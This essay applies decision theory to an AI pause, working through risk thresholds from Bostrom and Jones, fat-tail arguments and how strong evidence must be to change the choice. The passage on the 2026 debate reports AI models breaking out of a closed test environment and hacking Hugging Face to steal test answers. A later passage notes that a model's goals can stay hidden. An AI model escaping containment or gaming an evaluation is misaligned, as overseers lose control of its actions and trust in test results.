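# Why extreme views of alignment difficulty leave little research able to change a decision to pause AI

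## What does it mean for research to change a decision about pausing AI?

In medicine, a diagnostic test is worth ordering only if at least one of its possible results would change what the doctor does next. *Deciding when to test* (Hunink, Weinstein and colleagues, 2014) takes this rule from a poster in an emergency department. Before ordering a test, a doctor should ask what she will do if it is positive and what she will do if it is negative. "If the answers are the same, then don't do the test."

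The rule matters most for doctors who are already nearly certain. A doctor who is almost sure that a patient has a disease will treat it even after a negative result, because she knows that the test sometimes misses the disease. A doctor who is almost sure that the patient does not have it will hold off even after a positive result. Hunink and colleagues call the range between these cases a diagnostic "gray zone", where the result determines whether the doctor treats the patient. They add that the test must carry less risk to the patient than the benefit the doctor expects from a changed decision. Doctors often break the rule. According to *Appropriate use of diagnostic tests in medical practice*, half of the test results in one study led to no change in the patient's care.

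The same rule applies to a pause in AI development. Since 2023, some people have proposed temporarily halting work on more capable AI models, and one common argument is that researchers could use the time to learn whether such models are safe to build. That argument works only if some possible result would lead to a different choice. If a government would make the same decision about restarting development whatever the researchers found, it has no reason to wait for their results, and the case for the pause has to rest on something else.

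### Risk, threshold and finding

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time and the work that extends them. A pause is a halt to making frontier AI more capable, and resuming means ending that halt. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend, even when the system is more capable than they are.

A person's risk is the probability she gives that continuing to scale AI, which means building ever more powerful models, ends in an irreversible catastrophe. Because risk here is a belief, two people who have read the same papers can have very different risks. Her threshold is the risk at which she is indifferent between resuming and staying paused. She wants to stay paused if her risk is above it and to resume if her risk is below it. The threshold depends on what she thinks the world would gain and lose by resuming or by staying paused.

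Buying a used car shows how the terms fit together. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 20% chance that the car's gearbox is about to fail. That is her prior, the probability she holds before she sees new evidence. She will accept at most a 10% chance, so 10% is her threshold, and without more evidence she will walk away. But she can first pay a mechanic who judges gearboxes correctly five times out of six. His verdict is a finding, and her probability after hearing it is her posterior. If he passes the gearbox, her posterior is about 5%, and she buys the car. If he fails it, her posterior is about 56%, and she walks away, as she would have done without him.

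The inspection is worth something to her because one of the two verdicts would change what she does. The value of information is the gain she expects from choosing after she hears the verdict instead of before, and it is the most she should pay the mechanic.

Two other buyers with the same threshold look at the car. One saw a tow truck pull it out of a river and puts the chance of a bad gearbox at 95%. If the mechanic passes the gearbox, her estimate falls to about 79%, and she still walks away. The other has borrowed the car every weekend for years and puts the chance at 1%. If the mechanic fails the gearbox, her estimate rises to about 5%, and she still buys. Both give the mechanic's verdict as much weight as the first buyer does, but neither should pay for it, because it can't change her decision.

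A more skilled mechanic, who made only one mistake in a thousand inspections, could sway all three buyers. So whether a finding can change a decision depends on how far the prior lies from the threshold and how strong the evidence is. AI researchers have only so much time and can run only certain experiments, which limits how strong the evidence can be. An attainable finding is one that research could realistically produce before somebody has to decide. A prior is extreme if no attainable finding would move it across the threshold, and middling if one would. A middling prior need not be near 50%. The buyer at 20% holds a middling view only because her threshold is 10%. If she would accept no more than one chance in a thousand of a bad gearbox, the ordinary mechanic could not change her decision.

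Buying the car corresponds to resuming AI development, and the mechanic's inspection corresponds to whatever safety research people manage to do during the pause. One important difference is that the owner of a car with a bad gearbox can repair or sell it, whereas an AI catastrophe could be irreversible. Many people would therefore set their threshold for AI far below 10%.

### The choice as of December 2026

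The current debate began in July 2026. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a closed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. A week later employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the companies may be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for setting the pace deliberately. By August 2 the letter had 1,324 signatures (Willison, 2026). The signatories wanted the option of slowing down later and did not ask any company to slow down at once.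 Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an outside group, had talked to many of them and told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that "they don't want a pause".

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had signed the letter, and in September he went further. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that faster progress and the Hugging Face incident had persuaded him that companies should slow down now. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with governments such as China's. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also backed pacing, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta resisted a coordinated slowdown, according to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (ABC News, 2026). The White House preferred to leave the matter to the companies.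 At the end of September, six AI firms signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the administration's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

On November 30 Amodei published a second essay, with five principles for legislation. One is a waiting period, of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company may use a much more capable model to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself, and has put off training its next model from November to January. Congress has so far passed little, though Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects that to change when Democrats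 take over both chambers in January. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still called stopping "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not get there first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that people could not build it safely. In the terms above, he was saying that Anthropic has a threshold and that its present risk is below it.

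The next day Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued for the opposite policy in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown with China. If the talks fail and China seems set on racing, he thinks the country should resume, as slowly as it can without losing. He also estimated how long Anthropic's measures would delay AI progress. If companies kept to the 14-day wait throughout the coming period of rapid progress, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later. Postponing one training run by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by two or three days. These figures are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, but the measures clearly fall short of a pause.

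### Pacing, a pause and a ban

People in this debate use "pause" for several policies. Pacing, as Amodei and Altman use the word, means slowing frontier AI progress without halting it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, use the word more broadly, for any control over when AI above a given level of capability arrives, and their first option is a temporary pause. They suggest the government could enforce it by making companies spend all their computing power on running existing models for customers. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes a pause by a single company, which stops its large training runs and perhaps its smaller capability experiments, moves its staff to alignment and product work, and starts training again if its rivals do not follow.

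A permanent ban, or a moratorium with no planned end, is a much larger undertaking. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long warned of extinction from AI, holds that a stable long-term moratorium would have to be "lasting, global, and enforceable". The measures in MIRI's *Summary* (2026) include monitoring and restricting advanced computer chips and limiting the publication of better algorithms. *Deconfusing Pauses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes a moratorium, in which states ban further work towards superintelligence because they judge it too dangerous, from measures that only delay that work.

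The doctor's rule applies differently to each of these. Under a pause, somebody must eventually decide whether to resume, and research can affect that decision. Under a ban that nobody intends to lift, there is no such decision to make. Under pacing, findings could still affect how fast companies go, or show that they ought to stop.

A pause might also turn into a ban that nobody wanted. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that AI progress depends on the momentum of investment and that investors scare easily, so a pause would probably bring on an "AI winter", a long collapse in funding. Encouraging research results might then arrive when nobody could act on them. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds this kind of worry strange, because people are unlikely to forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters think.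 Neither offers much evidence, and the question is hard to test. But research can matter only if resuming remains possible, so the rest of the argument assumes a pause that people can end.

### Why alignment difficulty is the main unknown

A person's estimate of the risk depends on many things, including how carefully companies work, whether criminals get hold of the models, and what China does. Amodei objects to treating the danger as a fixed chance of disaster, since people can change the odds by how they build. He is right, so "risk" here has to include a guess about how people would behave if development went on. But how much careful behavior helps depends on how hard alignment is. If it is easy, companies that take ordinary care will probably get it right. If it is very hard, even the most careful company may fail, and people might have no chance to correct the failure.

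Alignment difficulty is also the unknown that is hardest to observe directly. Nolan notes that a system's goals may diverge from its developers' intentions in ways that stay hidden until the system has more autonomy or capability. A model's good behavior today is therefore weak evidence about how a far more capable successor will behave. If today's model behaves badly, developers may still be able to fix the next one.

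Amodei and Lifland both want companies to go more slowly, and they disagree largely about how long alignment will take. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two, spent well on alignment, could greatly reduce the danger. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years, and does not expect anyone to know within a year or two, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI. They also disagree about China, but if Lifland came to share Amodei's view of alignment, he would lose much of his case for an immediate pause. State lawmakers have tied pacing to alignment too. In a September letter, which the New York State Assembly (2026) published, the sponsors of three state AI laws called on the companies to work together to prevent a catastrophe from building highly capable AI "before solving problems of alignment and safety".

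A very pessimistic person believes alignment is so hard that building AI much more capable than people will almost certainly end in catastrophe. A very optimistic person believes developers will solve alignment problems as they arise, the way engineers usually do, so continuing is almost certainly safe and a pause only delays the benefits. A middling person doesn't know whether alignment will be easy or hard, and her estimate of the risk is close enough to her threshold for pausing that a good experiment could lead her to support or oppose a pause.

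All three might read the same finding, trust it, and move their probabilities in the same direction. The claim examined here is that only the middling person would then choose differently, because research can change a person's choice only if their probability is close enough to the point where they would switch for the research to move it past that point.

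## How low must the risk be before resuming makes sense?

Let G be what a person thinks the world would gain if AI development resumed and went well, and L what it would lose if development resumed and ended in catastrophe. She measures both against staying paused, so staying paused scores zero. If her risk is p, resuming brings G with probability 1 − p and costs L with probability p, so on average it is worth (1 − p)G − pL. Resuming is the better choice when that number is above zero, which happens when p is below G/(G + L). That fraction is her threshold:

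p* = G/(G + L)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of L to G. If a catastrophe would be as bad as success would be good, the threshold is 50%. The car buyer who accepts at most a 10% chance of a bad gearbox thinks buying a bad car is nine times as bad as buying a good one is good. If L is 99 times G, the threshold is 1%, and if L is a million times G, it is about one in a million.

The formula gets simpler when the catastrophe kills everyone. Let extinction be worth zero, success V, and staying paused W. Then the gain from success is V − W, the loss from catastrophe is W, and the threshold is 1 − W/V, which is the share of a successful outcome's value that a paused world would miss. People who disagree about the threshold mostly disagree about how much a paused world is worth compared with a successful one.

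### If only people now alive count

Bostrom (2026), a philosopher who has warned about the dangers of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) for more than two decades, sets one of the highest thresholds. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he calculates whether launching it would lengthen or shorten the lives of people alive today. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, for whom both having an operation and going without one are dangerous. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks aligned superintelligence could cure the diseases and reverse the aging that kill most of them.

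The average person has about 40 years left, since life expectancy worldwide is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. Healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries have roughly a 0.07% chance of dying each year. If superintelligence permanently lowered everyone's risk to that level, the average person would live another 1,400 years. So W is 40, V is 1,400, and the threshold is 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. Even with a 97% chance that everyone dies at once, people could expect an average of 42 more years (3% of 1,400), slightly more than they can now.

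This result depends mostly on the 1,400-year figure. Bostrom also considers a case in which superintelligence adds only 20 years, perhaps because aging turns out to be hard to stop. The choice is then between 40 years and 60, and the threshold drops to 33%. If he assumes that life after success would also be twice as good, the thresholds rise to 98.6% in the 1,400-year case and 66.7% in the 60-year case.

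Research can therefore change a decision by moving either the risk or the threshold. If doctors found a way to give people 200 more years without superintelligence, a paused world would be worth 240 years instead of 40, and the threshold would fall from 97% to about 83%.

Some people also value a year of life less the further off it is. If each year counts 3% less than the year before, the 40 years are worth about 18 and the 1,400 years about 33, so the threshold is about 44%. This is consistent with the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where, at that discount rate and if waiting makes AI no safer, people should launch at once when the risk is 20% and never when it is 50%. Bostrom adds that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, although it leaves their expected years unchanged. Anyone who would refuse it values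 their later years less than their earlier ones, which also lowers their threshold.

Bostrom does not recommend launching at a 97% risk. He says his models leave out a lot and do not settle policy by themselves. The simple model compares launching now with never launching, but most of his later calculations include the option of waiting while safety improves.

### If the gain is economic growth

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, analyzed the same gamble using the tools economists apply to consumption. The figures here are from the working paper, Jones (2023), rather than the 2024 journal article. In his main model, AI raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year and carries a single, immediate chance of killing everyone. His formula for the highest risk worth taking has the same form as before: one minus the ratio of the world's value without AI to its value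 with AI.

How low the risk must be depends heavily on how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Economists measure this with γ (gamma), the curvature of utility. At γ = 1, every doubling of a person's consumption adds the same amount to her welfare, so growth can raise welfare without limit. At γ = 2 or 3, each doubling adds much less than the one before, and welfare approaches a ceiling.

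Jones finds that society should accept a risk of up to 35% if γ is just above 1, but only 4.9% if γ is 2 and 1.9% if γ is 3. He bases his measure of welfare on how Americans value their own lives. They value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what a person consumes in a year. At γ = 2, this puts an average American's welfare today at 6 on a scale with a maximum of 7. If AI made consumption infinite overnight, welfare would rise to 7, a gain equal to one-seventh of the new level. But ordinary growth would deliver half of that gain anyway, after allowing for the lower weight on later years, so infinite wealth justifies a risk of only one in fourteen, or 7.1%. At γ = 3, it justifies a risk of only 2.6%.

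Longer lives raise the tolerable risk much more than greater wealth does, because the value of extra years isn't capped the way the value of extra wealth is. If AI also halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years instead of the 100 that Jones assumes without it, the tolerable risk with 10% growth rises from 4.9% to 29% at γ = 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% at γ = 3. Much of the disagreement between Bostrom and Jones is therefore a factual one about what AI would do for medicine, which can be researched without building superintelligence.

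Jones also uses a simpler model to show how abruptly a decision can flip. Society chooses how many years to run an AI that produces 10% growth and has a constant yearly chance of ending the world. If γ is 1 and the yearly chance is 1%, society should run the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction overall. If γ is still 1 but the yearly chance is 2%, society should shut the AI down immediately. A study that could tell a 1% yearly risk from a 2% one would be very valuable to that society. If γ is 2 and the yearly chance is 1%, society should run the AI for only four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%.

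Jones finds the implications of γ = 1 unappealing, and most estimates of γ from individuals' behavior are higher. But those estimates come from people's choices about money. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which uses the same kind of utility function, notes that doing so assumes people's willingness to shift consumption between years also governs humanity's willingness to risk extinction. The paper also raises the possibility that a few people with exceptionally low risk aversion will decide whether to deploy such AI. In that case, a γ of 1 or less might describe the decision better, even if it does not match most people's preferences.

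### What these models leave out

Bostrom's 2026 paper takes a "person-affecting" view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. This surprised many readers, because much of his earlier work was about the enormous number of people who might live in the future. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that the calculation leaves out the concern that he and others have for future generations. He also accuses Bostrom of preparing an excuse, so that if anyone calls the conclusions reckless, Bostrom can answer that they follow from the person-affecting view and aren't his own.

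Haggstrom also doubts that the model describes what living people want. He expects that an average person, asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 she would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, would not say 95%, 20% or even 1%, and would find the question absurd. He is guessing, but a person who refused a 1% chance would be treating the catastrophe as more than 99 times as bad as the long life is good, and an account that only adds up her own years cannot explain that. A reader who commented on Bostrom's paper suggested that it might be explained by people wanting their children to be happy, the world not to end, and to live in a world they understand.

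Bostrom agrees that an old person might want to wait for her grandchildren's sake, but he points out that young people love their parents and grandparents too, and he thinks the two effects roughly cancel. This argument applies only to affection among living people. He sets aside the wish for humanity to continue, leaving it to future work.

In Jones's model, a disaster certain to kill 10% of people is exactly as bad as a 10% chance that everyone dies, because each person faces the same risk of death. He notes that many people feel extinction is worse and that accounting for this could lower the tolerable risk, but he doesn't say by how much.

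Haggstrom's last objection is that at least a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anybody takes such a gamble, whatever the average gain in years. A person could accept all of Bostrom's arithmetic and still agree with Haggstrom about this.

### Counting future generations

More than twenty years earlier, Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) had included future people in the calculation. It estimated how many people could live around the stars in our part of the universe if humanity spread there. Even on its most cautious estimate, each second of delay loses more than ten trillion potential lives. Bostrom still concluded that reducing the risk of losing everything matters more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades. Lowering that risk by one percentage point is therefore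 worth a delay of more than 10 million years, since 10 million is 1% of a billion.

Suppose that a good future would last a billion years and that the pause can end. A person is choosing between resuming now and resuming after one more year of research, which would lower the risk from 10% to 9.9%. Waiting gives her a 90.1% chance of a good future that is one year shorter. The value of waiting, W, is therefore about 90.1% of V, so her threshold for resuming today is a risk of about 9.9%. Her risk is 10%, so she should wait. She faces the same choice every year, and she should keep waiting until another year of research would lower the risk by less than about one in a billion.

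On this view, whether she should wait depends on how much waiting would reduce the risk, not on the size of the risk alone. If the risk is only 0.1%, she should still wait if another year would bring it down to 0.09%. If the risk is 90% but she is sure that no research will ever reduce it, she has no reason to wait on this argument. She would need another reason to stay paused, such as that people could have a long and good future without superintelligence. If they could, W is large even if they never resume, and her threshold is low.

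The one-in-a-billion figure also leaves out the chance that war, a pandemic or some other danger destroys humanity during the wait. Bostrom's 2026 paper describes a model by Binder (2021) that includes these dangers. In that model, waiting stops being worthwhile when the proportional yearly gain in the chance of success falls to the yearly chance of extinction from other causes. If the chance of success is 80% and the other dangers add up to 0.1% a year, another year of research has to raise the chance of success by more than 0.08 percentage points. That is much more than one part in a billion, but still small enough to justify long delays while research is going well.

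One of Jones's results shows that caring about future generations can raise the tolerable risk. When he gives the future more weight and AI brings only wealth, the tolerable risk falls towards zero, because there is more to lose. When AI also makes lives longer, it rises above 90%, even at γ = 3, because never building the AI would deny longer lives to every future generation. However, Jones compares using AI now with never using it. If people can end the pause, future generations get the longer lives anyway, slightly later and at lower risk. So most of the case for patience depends on people being able to end the pause, and someone who expects it to become permanent has a reason to tolerate more risk even if she cares a great deal about the future.

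### If the possible loss has no limit

So far L has been a single number, but it stands for an average over catastrophes of many sizes, each weighted by its probability. The worst cases are usually so unlikely that they barely affect the average, but that changes if their probability falls too slowly as the losses grow. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance of losing 10, a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing 100, a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 1,000, and so on forever. Each case adds 1 to the expected loss, so the total has no limit. A distribution whose extreme cases are this likely has a heavy tail, or "fat tail".

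The economist Martin Weitzman showed in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that ordinary assumptions can lead to this situation. Nobody knows how widely future outcomes could vary, so people have to estimate it from a limited number of observations. Even if the true distribution is a bell curve, on which extreme cases are vanishingly rare, they have to allow for a much wider spread than the data suggest, and this fattens the tail of the distribution they use. In the worst cases people have almost nothing left, so a little extra consumption is enormously valuable to them. As the cases get worse, that value rises faster than their probability falls.

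Weitzman called the result the dismal theorem. Strictly, it concerns how much people should give up today for one guaranteed unit of future consumption, and the amount has no limit. More data improves estimates of ordinary outcomes, but no finite amount is enough to determine the probability of extreme disasters, because they hardly ever appear in the data. He was writing about global warming, but he listed "runaway computer systems" among a few other dangers that might deserve the same analysis.

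If a person thinks the expected loss from an AI catastrophe (L) is unlimited and the gain from success (G) is not, her risk threshold for resuming, G/(G + L), falls to zero. She should then stay paused at any risk above zero. Experiments can lower the probability of catastrophe but can't bring it to zero, so research can't change her decision, even if she puts the risk at only one in a billion.

In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), Nordhaus, another climate economist, disputes how often the theorem applies. He points out that it needs both a very fat tail and a utility function in which the harm becomes infinite as consumption approaches zero. He thinks the second condition leads to absurd results. If an asteroid might hit the Earth and deflecting it would cost $10 trillion, the theorem's assumptions imply that people should pay however small the probability of impact,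 even if it is one in 10^1,000,000. In practice, societies accept tiny chances of ruin when preventing them would cost too much.

He also tested the fat-tail condition, using falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Large falls were common, and in 1.1% of cases output dropped by more than half over ten years. But the tail was too thin for the theorem to apply unless people were more averse to risk than economists normally observe. This is useful evidence about wars and depressions but much weaker evidence about AI, since none of those countries experienced anything like losing control of a superintelligent system.

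Another of Nordhaus's points applies better to an AI pause. The theorem describes the expected loss in a single world and doesn't compare policies. If the worst outcomes are equally likely under every policy, they cancel out when the policies are compared. The decision to pause therefore depends on how much more likely those outcomes become if development resumes.

The most common reply is to put a limit on the loss. If humanity went extinct, each person now alive would lose about 40 years of life, a large but finite loss. Jones limits the loss by setting the value of death at zero, so he gets risk thresholds of a few percent from the same kind of utility function that gives Weitzman an infinite loss.

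Weitzman had considered this reply and didn't think it removed the problem. A limit replaces infinity with a very large number, and the result depends on that number, which nobody knows how to choose. In one of his examples, people value the survival of civilization at 1,000 times consumption per person, and there is at least a 0.5% chance of a disaster that would end it. They should give up at least 83% of their consumption to remove the danger. Still, a limit does make some difference to research, because Weitzman shows that once the worst possible loss is fixed, enough data eventually settles the estimate. If L is at most a million times G, the threshold is about one in a million instead of zero, and strong enough evidence could in principle bring a person's estimate of the risk below it.

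The benefits can have heavy tails too. If γ is 1 or less and AI makes consumption infinite, Jones finds that any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking. Bostrom remarks that if he had allowed for less ordinary possibilities, expected lifespan might be infinite both with superintelligence and without it. When G and L are both infinite, G/(G + L) is undefined, so we can't use the formula to decide whether to resume.

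A pause may also have a heavy tail of extreme losses. Weitzman wondered how to compare the tail risks of climate change with those of proposed remedies such as nuclear power and geoengineering. Bostrom lists several ways a pause could go badly, including a powerful enforcement system that pushes the world towards totalitarianism, and conflict between countries that accuse each other of cheating. So a person who argues that we should never resume because the possible losses are unlimited has to explain why she counts the extreme losses from resuming but not those from pausing.

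### Thresholds side by side

The thresholds in the table run from zero to 100%, so two people who agree about the risk can disagree about a pause because of their values or their hopes for medicine. A person who puts the risk at 10% has a threshold of 97% if she accepts Bostrom's 1,400 years, and only a devastating finding would stop her from resuming. If she instead thinks AI will bring only faster growth and her γ is 2, her threshold is 4.9%. She will want to stay paused, but a moderately reassuring finding could change her mind. Whether her 10% is an extreme prior or a middling one depends on which row of the table she believes.

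| What the person counts | If the world stays paused | If AI succeeds | Threshold (p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life for people now alive (Bostrom) | 40 years | 1,400 years | 97.1% |
| The same, with a small gain in lifespan | 40 years | 60 years | 33.3% |
| The same as the first row, with each year counting 3% less than the last | about 18 discounted years | about 33 discounted years | about 44% |
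| Consumption, γ just above 1 (Jones) | 2% growth | 10% growth | 35% |
| Consumption, γ = 2 | 2% growth | 10% growth | 4.9% |
| Consumption, γ = 3 | 2% growth | 10% growth | 1.9% |
| Consumption, γ = 2 | 2% growth | infinite consumption | 7.1% |
| Consumption and longer life, γ = 2 | 2% growth, 100-year lives | 10% growth, 200-year lives | 29% |
| All future generations, with a pause that people can end | a good future one year later, at lower risk | a good future now | the risk expected after another year of research, plus about one in a billion |
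| Unlimited expected loss, limited gain | – | – | 0 |
| Unlimited expected gain, limited loss | – | – | 100% |
| Unlimited expected loss and gain | – | – | undefined |

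## How strong must a finding be to change the decision?

Suppose a person's threshold is 10%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, gives the exact strength of the evidence she needs to change her choice from any prior, and it is simplest with odds. A risk of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, because there is one chance of catastrophe for every four chances of avoiding it. The rule is then a single multiplication:

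posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a finding is if one hypothesis is true than if the other is. Here the two hypotheses are that resuming would end in catastrophe (the dangerous case) and that it would not (the safe case). The mechanic in the car example is five times as likely to pass a good gearbox as a bad one, so a pass divides the odds of a bad gearbox by 5. The first buyer's odds fell from 1:4 (20%) to 1:20 (about 5%).

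A threshold of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Someone who puts the risk at 99% has odds of 99 to 1, so a reassuring finding must divide those odds by 891 (99 × 9) to reach the threshold. Someone who puts the risk at 1% has odds of 1 to 99, so an alarming finding must multiply them by 11.

| Prior risk | Choice before the finding | Finding needed | Likelihood ratio needed | Accuracy needed from a study with two possible results |
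|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | stay paused | reassuring | 891 | 99.9% |
| 90% | stay paused | reassuring | 81 | 98.8% |
| 50% | stay paused | reassuring | 9 | 90% |
| 5% | resume | alarming | about 2 | 68% |
| 1% | resume | alarming | 11 | 92% |
| 0.1% | resume | alarming | 111 | 99.1% |

The last column assumes that the study is right equally often in the safe case and the dangerous case. These figures bring a person only to the threshold, where she is indifferent, so changing her choice takes a slightly stronger finding.

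A test that passes every safe system reaches a ratio of 891 only if it wrongly passes no more than about one in 900 dangerous systems. The people at 99% and 1% are equally sure of themselves, but the pessimist needs a ratio 81 times as large as the optimist does, because 1% is much closer than 99% to a 10% threshold when measured in odds.

### What a study is worth

To put a value on a study, let success be worth 1 and catastrophe −9, which again makes the threshold 10%. Suppose researchers can run one study during the pause, and it gives the right answer 90% of the time, whether AI would lead to success or catastrophe. Each result then has a likelihood ratio of 9 in favor of the outcome it indicates.

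A person who sees a 20% chance that resuming is dangerous would stay paused without the study, which scores zero. With the study, she resumes if the result is reassuring. There is a 72% chance that resuming is safe and the study correctly shows it, and a 2% chance that resuming is dangerous and the study misses it. The first adds 0.72 to her expected score and the second subtracts 9 × 0.02, or 0.18, so the study is worth 0.54 to her, more than half the value of success.

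A person at 5% would resume without the study and expect to gain 0.95 − 0.45, or 0.5. If she follows the study's result, she expects to gain 0.81, so the study is worth 0.31 to her. Nearly all of that comes from cases where the result keeps her from making a terrible mistake.

A study can be worth at most the value of perfect information, which is the value of learning the truth for certain. Perfect information is worth 1 − p to someone who would otherwise stay paused, because she gains 1 if resuming is safe. It is worth 9p to someone who would otherwise resume, because she avoids a loss of 9 if resuming is dangerous.

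| Prior risk | Value of the 90% study | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 0.009 |
| 1% | 0 | 0.09 |
| 5% | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| 10% (the threshold) | 0.72 | 0.9 |
| 20% | 0.54 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0 | 0.1 |
| 99% | 0 | 0.01 |

Both columns peak at the threshold, although a person is most uncertain about the danger at 50%. If she starts at 50%, a reassuring result lowers her estimate to exactly 10%, where she is indifferent, and after an alarming result she still wants to stay paused. The study can't improve her choice, so it is worth nothing to her, even though learning the truth would be worth half as much as success. She could reasonably say that this study is useless and that research on the question is extremely important.

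If two 90% studies make independent errors and both are reassuring, their likelihood ratios multiply to 81, and a person at 50% falls to about 1%. She would resume only in that case, so the pair is worth 0.405 − 0.045, or 0.36, of the value of success to her, although either study alone is worth nothing. She might therefore see no point in a pause long enough for one study but strongly support one long enough for two.

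### Which beliefs a study can change

The 90% study can change the choice only of someone whose prior lies between 1.2% and 50%. To find these limits, take the odds at the threshold (1 to 9), divide them by 9 for the lower limit and multiply them by 9 for the upper one. The same study has a different window for every threshold:

| Threshold | Priors that the 90% study can move across it |
|---|---|
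| 1% | 0.11% to 8.3% |
| 10% | 1.2% to 50% |
| 50% | 10% to 90% |
| 97.1% (Bostrom's 1,400-year case) | 79% to 99.7% |

Someone who puts the risk at 5% holds a moderate view if her threshold for pausing is 1% or 10%, but an extreme one if it is 50%. With Bostrom's threshold, even someone who thinks humanity has a 50% chance of dying favors resuming so strongly that the study can't change her decision.

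Doctors have used this kind of calculation for more than forty years. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived a lower "testing" threshold and an upper "test-treatment" threshold, which are the limits of what Hunink and colleagues call the gray zone. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains how both follow from the threshold for treatment and the test's likelihood ratios. If pausing is the treatment and catastrophe is the disease, the 90% study has a testing threshold of 1.2% and a test-treatment threshold of 50%.

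Pauker and Kassirer also counted the risks of the test itself, which narrow the window. Suppose doing the study causes a loss of 0.1, a tenth of what success is worth. A person at 1.2% or 50% was only just willing to look at the result when there was no loss, so she now rejects the study, and the window shrinks to between 2.4% and 44%. But the loss may be larger for optimists than for pessimists. If the main loss from a pause is the delay in AI's benefits, waiting for the study causes that delay when the decision maker is an optimist who would otherwise resume. A pessimist would stay paused anyway, so she loses only the researchers' time and money, a loss that may be small. In that case only the lower limit rises, and optimists have less reason than pessimists to wait for research of the same quality.

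The sharp edges of the window come partly from assuming that a study has only two possible results. Mungan's *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* argues that many medical tests give graded results, and that doctors who reduce them to a yes or no order too few tests. The same applies to safety research. Suppose the 90% study can be strongly or mildly reassuring, with probabilities of 30% and 60% in the safe case and 1% and 9% in the dangerous case. The probabilities of alarming results are the same with the two cases swapped. The study is still right 90% of the time, but a strong result now has a likelihood ratio of 30, and the window widens from 1.2%–50% to about 0.4%–77%. For the person at 50%, the study's value rises from zero to about 0.1.

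### Gathering evidence until it is enough

A pessimist might object that researchers could keep running studies until the evidence is strong enough. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) describes a method for deciding when to stop, called the sequential probability ratio test. After every observation, the statistician multiplies the likelihood ratios so far. If the product rises above an upper limit, she accepts one hypothesis, and if it falls below a lower limit, she accepts the other. Otherwise, she takes another observation. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

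*Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems* (Arrow, Blackwell and Girshick, 1949) puts a cost on each observation and on each mistaken choice. This fits a pause well, because at each stage a government can resume, decide not to resume, or pay for another round of research.

For a person who starts with a prior, the best rule again has two cutoffs. QuantEcon's *A Bayesian Formulation of Friedman and Wald's Problem*, a lecture with worked code, calculates them for an example in which choosing the wrong hypothesis costs 25 either way and each observation costs 1.25. The decision maker should keep gathering evidence only while her probability is between about 26% and 79%. In 500 simulations that began at 50%, she stopped after an average of 2.8 observations and was right 80% of the time. When each observation costs twice as much, she stops sooner and makes more mistakes.

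Someone whose prior is outside the cutoffs should not make even one observation, even if she could make as many as she liked. Some evidence would change her mind, but she expects reaching it to cost more than it is worth. In the example with G = 1 and L = 9, unlimited research is worth at most 0.01 to a person at 99%, so she should not begin if the first study costs more than that. At the threshold the limit is 0.9, so nobody should run a study that costs that much.

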